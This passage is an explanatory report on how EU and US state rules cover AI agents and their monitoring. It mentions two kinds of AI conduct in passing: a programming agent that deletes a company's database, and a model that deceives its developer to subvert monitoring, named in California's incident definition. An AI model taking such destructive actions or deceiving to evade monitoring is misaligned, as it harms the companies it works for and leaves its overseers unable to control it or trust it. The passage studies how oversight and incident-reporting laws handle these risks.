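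These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU adopted the law on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

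Technical standards could turn the general duty into specific procedures, but the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

Even then, these rules will not cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A programming agent that deletes a company's database might not be high-risk, for example. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

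American state laws focus on incidents and developers' disclosures. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and normally to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois will also require independent audits.

California's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It does not include a monitor that stops working, or one that an engineer switches off and forgets to turn back on. Auditors in Illinois could ask to see a list of bypasses, but reporting rules built around serious incidents are unlikely to reveal a monitoring outage that caused no known harm.
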